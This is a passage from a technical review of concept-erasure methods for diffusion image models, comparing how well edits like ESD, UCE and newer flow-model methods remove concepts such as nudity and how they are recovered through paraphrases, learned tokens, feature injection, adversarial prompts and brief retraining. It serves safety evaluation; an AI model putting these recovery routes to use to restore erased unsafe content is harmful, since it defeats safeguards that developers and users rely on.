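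If an edit has removed a concept, no input should make the model draw it, and retraining the model to do so should take about as long as teaching it something new. If the edit has only separated the concept from its name, descriptions, pictures or learned tokens may still make the model draw it, and a little retraining should restore it.

Deleting Receler's eraser, or replacing Diff-QuickFix's edited text encoder with the public one, restores the concept completely, so neither method removes it from the model. UCE, ESD-x and the safer version of Forget-Me-Not change only cross-attention, so the other layers keep whatever they had learned about the concept's appearance. Experiments on all five methods can still show how easily a concept comes back and by which route.

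However, recovering a concept does not prove that the edited model had kept it. A detailed description, a picture or a short course of training all carry information about the concept, and a strong enough search might give a model something it had never learned. The best control would be a model trained from the start without the concept. If a procedure failed on that model but worked on the edited one, the edited model must have kept something. None of the main experiments below includes such a model, so their value depends on weaker controls. None tests Diff-QuickFix, and Receler and Forget-Me-Not appear in one study each.

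### Descriptions that avoid the name

In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested ESD, UCE and Forget-Me-Not on 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artistic styles, 30 company logos and 7 kinds of unsafe content. The benchmark has 13 metrics, which cover erasure, retention of other concepts, efficiency, image quality and social bias. To test erasure without naming the concepts, they had ChatGPT write five short and five long descriptions of each one. One description of a dog mentions a wagging tail and a love of walks. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier found the target concept.

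| Target and prompt | Unedited | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, name | 94.3% | 10.3% | 17.4% |
| Objects, long description | 76.8% | 38.3% | 26.2% |
| Styles, name | 67.8% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Styles, long description | 10.9% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Logos, name | 42.7% | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Logos, long description | 15.8% | 10.8% | 11.5% |
| Unsafe content, name | 52.9% | 19.5% | 37.6% |
| Unsafe content, long description | 39.4% | 29.3% | 33.3% |

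The unedited model also draws the target less often from a description than from a name, so the proportional reductions matter most. ESD removed 89% of the objects the unedited model drew from a name, but only 50% of those it drew from a long description. UCE removed 82% and 66%, respectively. The reduction is smaller for descriptions in all four domains. This is better evidence for the disconnection view than the visual synonym results in *AEGIS*, which showed no such gap, because here the researchers compared prompts with and without the name.

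Wei and colleagues note that tests on celebrities can't show whether a concept is gone or only separated from its name, because the unedited model generated the right person from a long description only 7.5% of the time.

A long description also gives the model details to draw. The one for Van Gogh lists starry nights, cypress trees and thick brushwork, and a model never trained on his paintings could follow some of that. Synonyms and nicknames supply much less detail, so they make a cleaner test. With these, ESD removed 70% of the objects and UCE 66%, still clearly less than with the plain names. The extra detail in the long descriptions made no difference for UCE.

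UCE did better than ESD on descriptions of objects, which is a little surprising because UCE is the method that most directly remaps words. Wei and colleagues describe ESD as an edit to cross-attention, so they probably used ESD-x, and their results don't show how ESD-u would have done.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Forget-Me-Not did not remove objects even when the prompt named them. The edited model drew them in 94.2% of pictures, compared with 92.7% for the unedited model. It did reduce recognition of named styles from 52.5% to 23.8%, but recognition of other, randomly chosen styles also fell, from 53.0% to 17.2%. These results provide little evidence on whether a concept is gone or only separated from its name, because the edit either left the name working or damaged styles in general.

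The same study also found side effects. After an object was removed, ESD models still drew 87.8% of randomly chosen objects but only 74.6% of similar ones, compared with about 94% for both before the edit. UCE models drew 93.4% and 86.0%. The study's main results support its conclusion that ESD increases gender bias, but not that it increases ethnic bias. By the CLIP measure, pictures for neutral prompts moved closer to pictures of men, while the ethnic gaps stayed the same or shrank.

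### Erasing a concept in many contexts

In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that a single keyword is too narrow a target. They added random noise to the prompt vectors for "church" in an unedited model. A classifier still ranked "church" among its top five labels for 91% of the pictures at a noise ratio of 0.3, 54% at 0.5 and 2% at 1.0. A concept therefore occupies a region around its name, and an edit fitted to one point may miss part of that region.

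Their remedy is to train on the target in many contexts and pair each prompt with an anchor in the same context, such as "Henry Cavill waving" with "a man waving". If $k$ is the context, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,k+c_{\text{target}},t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,k+c_{\text{anchor}},t)\rVert^2\right].$$

"Waving" appears on both sides, so the loss does not train the model to forget it. This pairing matters a great deal. Erasing five objects with ESD and a keyword removed the target from 89.1% of pictures, and the model still drew other objects correctly in 47.0%. Adding contexts only to the target raised removal to 98.7% but lowered correct drawing of other objects to 35.0%. With paired contexts, the figures were 95.4% and 73.0%.

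Adding paired contexts to ESD also reduced the number of exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts from 377 to 212, compared with 743 for the unedited model. If the keyword edit had already removed nudity from the model, the contexts would have had nothing left to remove. The two versions may differ in more than contexts, though, because Pham and colleagues describe ESD as training towards a neutral anchor, which isn't its original loss.

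Their results for UCE are less useful because their version mixes contexts into the target's vector but leaves 99.9% of the weight on the original vector. Any improvement probably comes more from the contexts they also added to the preservation set. Their version reduced detected body parts from 253 to 196, while the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.27 to 29.30.

They suggest that training on contexts removes the concept itself and not just its link to the name, but their attack results don't fully support this. Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded 46% to 54% of the time against AP, another training-based method, and still 39% to 41% of the time after they added contexts to it.

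### Learned tokens and starting pictures

Besides typing prompts, users of image models learn tokens for their own subjects through textual inversion and start from existing pictures. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested ESD, UCE and Receler, but not Forget-Me-Not or Diff-QuickFix, with both of these other kinds of input. They erased the ten CIFAR-10 classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used the detector from Receler's paraphrase test. The unedited model drew the target class in 96.1% of pictures from plain prompts.

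| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Token learned on the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Token learned on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Noise recovered from a picture, using the edited model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The edits still block many tokens learned on the unedited model, which capture the concept as that model represented it. When a token is learned on the edited model instead, it can be any token that still produces the concept, and models edited with ESD or UCE then hardly differ from the unedited model. This fits the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that erasure misses tokens far from the ones it trains on, which may also explain why even Receler failed more than half the time.

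Textual inversion can also teach a model particular pets or belongings that it has never seen, so these results don't prove that the edited models had kept the concept. A model with no concept of airplanes might still assemble something like one from wings, metal and sky. Weng and colleagues did not test a model that had never learned the class.

The test that starts from a picture gives much weaker evidence. It uses the edited model to convert a picture of the target into noise, then generates an image from that noise with an empty prompt. This should return roughly the original picture, whatever it shows. The three methods also score almost the same, which suggests that the test measures reconstruction rather than erasure. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered noise already contains the concept.

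Their own defence, IRECE, gives further evidence that much of what came back was already in the supplied noise. Partway through generation, it replaces the region that shows the target with fresh noise, which lowers the rates from 93–95% to 35–54%. Their conclusion that existing methods disrupt the alignment of text and images without fully erasing concepts may well be right, but the learned tokens support it far better than the starting pictures do.

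### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two possible effects of an edit. In "guidance-based avoidance", the model steers away from the concept when a prompt asks for it but could still draw it. In "destruction-based removal", the concept itself becomes improbable, and the model draws the nearest thing it still can. Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who both worked on ESD and UCE, are coauthors of the paper.

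The tests covered ten objects and three styles erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE and several other methods, but not Forget-Me-Not, Receler or Diff-QuickFix. One of the other methods, gradient ascent, trains the model to get worse at generating the concept. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. In the column for completed pictures, the unedited model carried out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model did the rest.

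| Method | Name | Learned token | UnlearnDiff prompt | Completed picture | Extra noise during generation | Other concepts, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
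| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

When the prompt names the concept, all six methods appear about equally successful, but their results differ widely on the other tests. Lu and colleagues conclude that UCE and both versions of ESD make the model avoid the concept, while gradient ascent comes closer to destroying it. ESD-u falls between the extremes on the tests with learned tokens and completed pictures, as expected of an edit that extends beyond cross-attention. RECE resists optimised prompts well but learned tokens badly, so a single attack is a poor measure of how much of the concept remains.

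The model erased with gradient ascent is also a partial control. If a learned token or a half-finished picture were enough to give any model the concept, these tests would have worked on that model too. General damage can't fully explain why they didn't, because the model still drew about half of the other concepts correctly. But gradient ascent may leave a model that actively suppresses the concept, which is different from one that never learned it. Testing whether the damaged model can learn a token for some other object would help, because if it can't, its failure with the erased concept is weak evidence.

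In one test, the edited models filled in the blanked-out centre of a picture of the target. A classifier recognised the target in 62% to 69% of the completed pictures for every method, compared with 78% for the unedited model. But the blank covered less than a fifth of the picture, so the classifier could often rely on the rest. The CLIP score for the filled-in area alone is more informative. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, about 27 for UCE and ESD-x, and 23.9 for ESD-u.

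The figures for extra noise come from the best of 24 pictures per prompt, as judged by CLIP. Choosing the best picture raises the success rate even if each attempt rarely works. When another group later ran this test with only one picture per prompt, it succeeded about 4% of the time on average, though with partly different methods and concepts.

Lu and colleagues also tracked what replaced the concept as they strengthened each edit. Gradient ascent tended to settle on one consistent alternative, while ESD produced varied pictures more like those from an empty prompt. This fits their two accounts, but they note that a model that avoids the concept can also settle on a consistent alternative and that the division isn't absolute. Their ESD edits used 200 training steps instead of the original 1,000 and only doubled the learning rate, so a full-strength edit might have resisted more.

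### Adding features inside the denoiser

The tests described so far change the model's input or how it generates. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the activity inside the denoiser and left the prompt and weights alone. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, on the unedited model. They then looked for features whose response to the concept had weakened after the edit. During generation, they added the unedited model's typical response for 30 of these features to the edited model.

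The study covers ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE and three other methods, but not Forget-Me-Not, Receler or Diff-QuickFix. It tried each of the six methods on 13 concepts, and 67 of the 78 combinations suppressed the concept well enough to test. The table shows how often detectors found the concept in new scenes after the addition, for seven of the concepts.

| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
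| Cat | 74% | 10% | 76% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Truck | 96% | 79% | 62% |
| Nudity | 71% | 48% | 59% |
| Spider-Man | 24% | 4% | 55% |
| Van Gogh | 12% | 0% | 15% |
| Seurat | 94% | 55% | 78% |

Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if the chosen features beat randomly chosen ones by at least 20 points and a statistical test confirmed the difference. By this rule, they recovered 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but 14 of the 39 for styles, characters and logos. Of the 13 concepts, they recovered eight after erasure with ESD-x, nine after UCE and five after ESD-u.

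The study has the best controls of the six. With one method of choosing the layers, the selected features brought back the concept in 40% of pictures on average, compared with 2% for random features and 4% for features from the wrong concept. With the other method, the rate was 22%, compared with 4% for features whose response had survived the edit. The low rates for the controls make it clear that disturbing the model is not enough to bring the concept back.

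These controls don't show whether the recovered cat came from the edited model or from the added features, whose values come from the unedited model. Adding those features can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so Shi and colleagues leave open how much the edited model had retained. The remaining layers still have to turn the 30 feature values into a picture. ESD-x and UCE leave those layers mostly unchanged, so recovery with these methods is unsurprising. The five recoveries with ESD-u are stronger evidence that the edited model retained some of the concept, although this study also trained ESD for only 200 steps.

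Detectors may also count a picture as a recovery when the concept has only partly returned. Some pictures showed cat fur without a cat, and many bicycle pictures filled the scene with repeated frames in place of the person in the prompt. The recovered Seurat pictures were mostly surfaces of dots. Adding "a pointillist painting" to the classifier's options cut their success rate from 94% to 19% for ESD-x and from 78% to 22% for UCE, while the rate for the unedited model's Seurat pictures fell by at most 13 points.

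The high rates are exploratory, because results on the test scenes influenced some choices in the method, and the table uses the better of two ways of choosing layers. When Shi and colleagues fixed everything in advance and tested cats with UCE again on new pictures, detectors found a cat in 7 of 48 (15%), and in none of 48 with random features. The effect is real but much smaller than 76%. In a sample from the same combination, three human raters judged that 10 of 20 pictures showed the cat in the right scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

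Failing to recover a concept doesn't show that it is gone. The selected features mostly failed to recover the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, but adding the average difference across all of the layer's activity brought their brushwork back. The styles had looked erased only because the test used the wrong kind of direction.

### Restoring the concept by further training

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) asked whether brief retraining restores a concept that ESD or UCE has erased. They did not test Forget-Me-Not, Receler or Diff-QuickFix. They retrained each edited model once with DreamBooth, a common method for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures, and once on noise predictions for the concept.

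A classifier recognised the ten test objects in 74.9% of the original model's pictures, 0.5% after ESD and 11.2% after UCE. Retraining on noise predictions raised the rate to 76.7% for ESD and 48.8% for UCE, and DreamBooth raised it to 47.0% and 58.3%. In a timing test on one object, this took between four and just over six minutes on one graphics card.

Liu and Zhang infer that the concepts had stayed in the model. DreamBooth can't establish this, because its purpose is to teach a model concepts it lacks. After UCE, it raised recognition of chain saws to 98.5%, above the original model's 77.3%, so it must have added something to the model as well as restoring the concept. It also reduced recognition of golf balls from 68.5% to 15.0%, which is hard to explain as reactivation.

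The other kind of retraining could be stronger evidence, depending on which model supplied its noise predictions. The paper's notation suggests the unedited model, in which case the edited model may have copied the concept from it. Elsewhere, the paper refers to signals within the erased model. If those signals alone restored 76.7% recognition, it would be hard to argue that ESD had removed the objects.

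The unedited model can evidently draw cassette players, so they can't serve as a control for whether a few minutes of retraining could teach a model an object it didn't know. The classifier recognised only 6.8% of the unedited model's pictures of them, and retraining never raised this above 9.8%. But Pham and colleagues found "cassette player" among the classifier's top five guesses for 97% of the unedited model's pictures, so the low scores evidently arise because the classifier ranks a similar label first.

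The results for styles are too inconsistent to add much evidence. The score for Caravaggio rises from 0.226 in the original model to 0.971 after ESD and DreamBooth, which is far above normal CLIP similarities between an image and a text. The original model also has two different scores for Picasso.

Whether a user restores the concept or teaches it again makes little practical difference to a developer who releases edited weights, since either takes only minutes. The training time is weak evidence about what the edit removed, because Liu and Zhang didn't measure how long the same training takes to teach a model a similar object that was absent from its training data.

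## Whether the edits work on transformer-based image models

Most results so far come from versions of Stable Diffusion that use a U-Net. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Z-Image use a transformer instead. *GEM*, a paper that presents an erasure method for transformer-based models, notes that erasure research has struggled to keep up with this change.

### Joint attention, T5 and velocities

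FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, explain that its attention layers join the text and image tokens into one sequence:

$$A=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad Q=[Q_{\text{text}};Q_{\text{image}}],\qquad K=[K_{\text{text}};K_{\text{image}}].$$

The part of $A$ in which image tokens attend to text tokens serves the same function as cross-attention in Stable Diffusion 1.4. But the prompt vectors stay fixed there, whereas here the text tokens also have queries, so their vectors change from layer to layer and depend on the image being generated.

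FLUX.1 has a second text encoder, T5, which has no causal mask. Its output of 256 vectors with 4,096 numbers each is about 18 times the size of CLIP's. Fan and colleagues found that the words with T5 vectors closest to "nude" were "lean", "deer" and "girl". Distances between T5 vectors are therefore a poor way to choose synonyms or neighbours for an edit, at least for single words.

The third difference is flow matching. Training mixes noise $\epsilon$ with a clean latent $z$ along a straight line, and the network predicts the velocity along that line:

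$$z_t=(1-t)\,\epsilon+t\,z,\qquad v=z-\epsilon.$$

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the double-projection method, say this makes ESD incompatible with such models because ESD works on predicted noise. That is wrong. Since $\epsilon=z_t-t\,v$, a velocity prediction is also a noise prediction, and substituting it into ESD's target gives

$$v_{\text{target}}=v_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\left[v_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-v_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right].$$

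This is ESD's original formula with velocities in place of noise, and Fan and colleagues use it.

### What happens to the five methods

On transformer-based models, ESD uses the same loss, but the choice between ESD-x and ESD-u no longer applies because the attention layers process text and image together. Developers usually train LoRA adapters (small low-rank updates to the weights) instead. The edit may also have less effect on FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version that runs without classifier-free guidance. In the earlier single-number example, guidance turned a learned prediction of −0.1 into −2.05, but on Schnell the prediction would stay at −0.1.

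Forget-Me-Not can still lower the attention to the concept's words, since those words have their own columns in $A$. But other text tokens can pick up the concept's meaning, both in T5 and in the joint attention layers. Fan and colleagues found that setting the concept's columns to zero removed it from simple prompts, but misspellings such as "soccerrs" and "Nikke" brought it back.

UCE is the hardest to adapt. Its formula requires text vectors that are known in advance, but after the first joint attention layer those vectors depend on the image. In some of FLUX.1's layers, the same matrices process both text and image tokens, so editing a word's key or value would also change the image features directly. Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by applying the formula to the model's embedding layers, before attention begins. They illustrate the result with pictures of a cassette player,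 which are little evidence of how well the method works in general.

Diff-QuickFix can still edit CLIP, but HiRM's partial transfer suggests that editing CLIP alone isn't enough. A replacement would have to edit both CLIP and T5, as TEA does. Finding the right layer in T5 may be difficult, since causal tracing didn't locate concepts in any single place in DeepFloyd's T5 encoder.

Receler's eraser normally sits after a cross-attention layer, which joint-attention models lack. It could instead correct the image tokens after joint attention, using a mask taken from their attention to the concept's words. This seems workable but would need testing, especially because later layers could reintroduce the concept from the text tokens.

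### EraseAnything

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *EraseAnything*, presented what they describe as the first erasure method designed for flow-based models. It trains LoRA adapters with a combination of losses, which Fan and colleagues set out in their extended version. Two of them remove the target: ESD's loss on velocities, and a penalty on the attention to the concept's words,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}=\sum_{k=i}^{j}A_{\cdot k}.$$

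This is close to Forget-Me-Not's loss, but without the square. The program shuffles the words in the training prompts so that the adapter doesn't just learn to suppress a fixed position.

Another term keeps the velocities for other concepts unchanged, such as "girl" when the target is "nude". The last term compares attention features for the target, $F$, with those for a synonym, $F_{\text{syn}}$, and for three unrelated concepts chosen by a language model, $F_i$:

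$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RSC}}=\log\frac{\sum_i\exp(F\cdot F_i/\tau)}{\exp(F\cdot F_{\text{syn}}/\tau)}.$$

Here $\tau$ controls how strongly the largest similarities dominate. Fan and colleagues want to move the target towards the unrelated concepts and away from its synonym. Minimising the formula as printed would do the opposite, so the numerator and denominator are presumably swapped.

Erasure and preservation often push the model's parameters in different directions, so *EraseAnything++* raises the weight of the preservation losses whenever they grow by more than a set tolerance and lowers it otherwise.

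### FlowErase-RL: rewarding pictures without the concept

*FlowErase-RL* (May 2026) has no target velocity. For each prompt, the model generates a group of pictures, a program scores them, and training makes the pictures with above-average scores more probable. For nudity, the score is

$$r=s_{\text{neutral}}-2\,s_{\text{sensitive}}+\text{CLIP}(x,c'),$$

where the first two terms come from a nudity detector and $c'$ is the same prompt without the nudity. For objects and styles, only the CLIP term remains. Other batches use unrelated prompts and reward pictures that match the prompt and resemble a reference picture. Their share rises when erasure is going well and falls when it isn't.

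The paper compared the method on FLUX.1 Schnell with adapted versions of ESD and EraseAnything, and with *Differential Vector Erasure* (DVE, 2026), which corrects the velocity during generation without changing any weights. The object columns give recognition as a share of the original model's, averaged over the ten Imagenette classes. FID and CLIP score are for the nudity edit.

| Method | Exposed body parts, I2P | Erased objects | Other objects | FID | CLIP score |
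|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 602 | 100% | 100% | 21.98 | 31.33 |
| ESD | 419 | 54.8% | 55.4% | 21.60 | 31.06 |
| EraseAnything | 360 | 79.0% | 71.7% | 23.23 | 30.77 |
| DVE | 201 | 3.8% | 19.4% | 23.89 | 30.16 |
| FlowErase-RL | 53 | 0.8% | 98.1% | 21.27 | 32.57 |

ESD reduced recognition of the erased objects and the other objects almost equally, so its erasure wasn't selective. EraseAnything reduced recognition of the other objects slightly more than recognition of its targets. These results are bad enough to suggest that the adapted baselines needed better settings.

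FlowErase-RL's advantage is large, but its CLIP score is weak evidence of preserved quality. Training directly rewards high CLIP scores, partly on captions from COCO, which is also the source of the test captions. The count of exposed male genitals also rose from 4 to 11 after the edit, perhaps because the detector used for the reward fails to detect them.

The method also had trouble with several targets. Erasing ten objects together raised FID on 10,000 captions from 43.55 to 75.07. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing nudity cut the number of body parts from 743 to 29 but raised FID from 34.86 to 56.38. The paper suggests that the smaller model is easier to edit and to damage.

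### FlowErase-OPD: combining twelve edits

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FlowErase-OPD*, address the problem of several targets. (This August paper comes from a different group from Orthogonal Concept Erasure.) They first train a separate FlowErase-RL model for each of twelve concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style and ten objects. These models then act as teachers for a single student. The student generates pictures, and at every step training compares its next latent, $\mu_{\text{student}}$, with the one the relevant teacher would produce from the same point:

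$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{z_t\sim\text{student}}\left[\sum_t\tfrac12\lVert\mu_{\text{student}}(z_t)-\mu_{\text{teacher}}(z_t)\rVert^2\right].$$

The original model serves as the teacher for everyday captions. Training spends more time on the concepts that the student still handles badly.

With all twelve concepts erased, the I2P prompts produced 66 exposed body parts, compared with 482 when ESD erased the same twelve together. Objects were recognisable at 0.62% of the original rate, compared with 84.9% for ESD. FID was 42.05, slightly better than the original model's 43.55.

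The paper's main results combine the best (lowest) figures for nudity and objects, which seem to come from different stages of training. After 1,000 epochs, 10.96% of the body parts and 5.24% of the objects remained. After 4,000 epochs, 12.79% of the body parts and 0.62% of the objects remained. The difference for nudity is small.

How well distillation works depends largely on the teacher models. When Sun and colleagues used ESD models as teachers on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 356 body parts remained in the student's images, compared with 357 in the ESD teacher's. Distillation preserved the quality of the separate edits but didn't improve it.

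### OPSD-Erase: correcting each step with a safe prompt

*OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) doesn't need separate teachers. The edited model generates from a prompt for the target, such as "cat", while a frozen copy of the original model calculates the next step for the same scene with a harmless replacement, such as "dog". Training moves the edited model's step closer to the frozen copy's. This applies Concept Ablation's idea of an anchor to the latents that the edited model itself reaches. For unrelated prompts, both copies receive the same text, which keeps the edited model close to the original.

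Zheng and colleagues argue that other edits fail because they train on the wrong latents. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, they measured how far each edited model's steps were from the safe steps. Concept Ablation's error grew as generation moved away from the original model's path, and UCE's stayed large throughout. OPSD-Erase's error was low, as expected, because it trains on this quantity. They didn't measure ESD. ESD already trains on latents from the model being edited, so the choice of latents can't be the main reason it does worse. Its negative target and lack of a preservation term seem more likely causes.

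Their transformer tests use Z-Image and an "ESD-style" edit with adapters. The unedited model scores 61.21 on GenEval, where higher is better. The row for ten objects gives their average.

| Erased from Z-Image | Target found: original | Target found: ESD-style | Target found: OPSD-Erase | GenEval: ESD-style | GenEval: OPSD-Erase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content (I2P) | 10.6% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 54.05 | 59.05 |
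| Seven kinds of unsafe content (I2P) | 12.2% | 1.3% | 4.1% | 14.48 | 55.23 |
| Ten objects together | 97% | 20% | 0% | 15.24 | 60.07 |
| Cat, wording as in training | 100% | 14% | 0% | 55.49 | 57.48 |
| Cat, new wording | 100% | 52% | 0.5% | 55.49 | 57.48 |

ESD's approach can evidently work on a transformer, since it removed most sexual content with moderate side effects. It failed when it had to remove many things at once, as it did on Stable Diffusion. When it targeted seven kinds of content, the model could hardly follow prompts any more, so the low rate of unsafe images doesn't count as a success.

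The results for cats are the clearest sign in these tests that erasure can depend on a prompt's wording. Half of the new prompts were in Chinese, and ESD-style left cats in more than half of the pictures. OPSD-Erase was trained on 1,000 English prompts for the concept and still worked on the new ones.

The ESD-style edit removed far more nudity from Z-Image than the adapted ESD did from FLUX.1 Schnell. Guidance may be one reason, because Zheng and colleagues generated their Z-Image pictures with a guidance scale of 4, while Schnell uses none. The two tests also used different training settings and counted nudity differently.

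Zheng and colleagues did not try UCE on Z-Image. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, sexual content appeared in 34.69% of I2P pictures before erasure, 8.16% with UCE and 0.54% with OPSD-Erase. They acknowledge that OPSD-Erase needs a well-chosen replacement and takes more resources to train than simpler edits. They didn't test whether input pictures can bring a concept back, and they excluded further training of the released weights.

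### The FLUX.1 test by Huang and colleagues

Huang and colleagues, who developed AEGIS, tested EraseAnything on FLUX.1-dev, a slower version of FLUX than Schnell. They did not test any of the five original methods. The table gives the unsafe-output rates they reported for nudity.

| Test | Unedited | Negative prompt | Safe Latent Diffusion | EraseAnything | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 37.00% | 16.42% | 34.33% | 37.31% | 13.43% |
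| MMA-Diffusion | 39.00% | 16.42% | 32.84% | 22.39% | 7.46% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 86.32% | 68.66% | 85.07% | 70.15% | 47.76% |
| Visual synonyms | 85.39% | 67.16% | 70.15% | 80.60% | 39.70% |
| CLIP score | 30.56 | 30.33 | 31.08 | 30.83 | 30.80 |
| FID | 67.49 | 85.53 | 71.83 | 66.54 | 67.56 |

EraseAnything had no visible effect on I2P and almost none on implicit prompts, though it reduced nudity on the two adversarial sets. Image quality hardly changed, as expected from a weak edit. A plain negative prompt removed more nudity on all four sets, but with a much worse FID. AEGIS did best but was far less effective than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where its rates were between 1% and 9%.

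The samples were probably small. Nearly all the rates for the defended models are multiples of 1/67, such as 25/67 for EraseAnything on I2P, while the unedited model's rates match whole numbers of prompts in the full sets. If each defence had only 67 pictures per set, chance could shift a rate near 37% by about 12 points either way, and the unedited model may have received different prompts. The unedited model's Ring-A-Bell rate is 86.32% for violence, the same as for nudity. That matches 82 of the 95 nudity prompts but no whole number of the 235 violence prompts, so EraseAnything's apparent fall to 16.60% on the violence set is unreliable. On implicit prompts for violence, the rate fell only from 57.85% to 55.37%.

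The much better results in the method papers are mostly for newer methods that Huang and colleagues didn't test. The disagreement about EraseAnything is smaller. *FlowErase-RL* found that EraseAnything removed 40% of exposed body parts, but counting body parts instead of pictures also made ESD-u look more effective on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *FlowErase-RL* also used all the I2P prompts rather than Huang and colleagues' harder selection. These differences, the small samples and the different versions of FLUX.1 could together explain the gap even if neither test was wrong.
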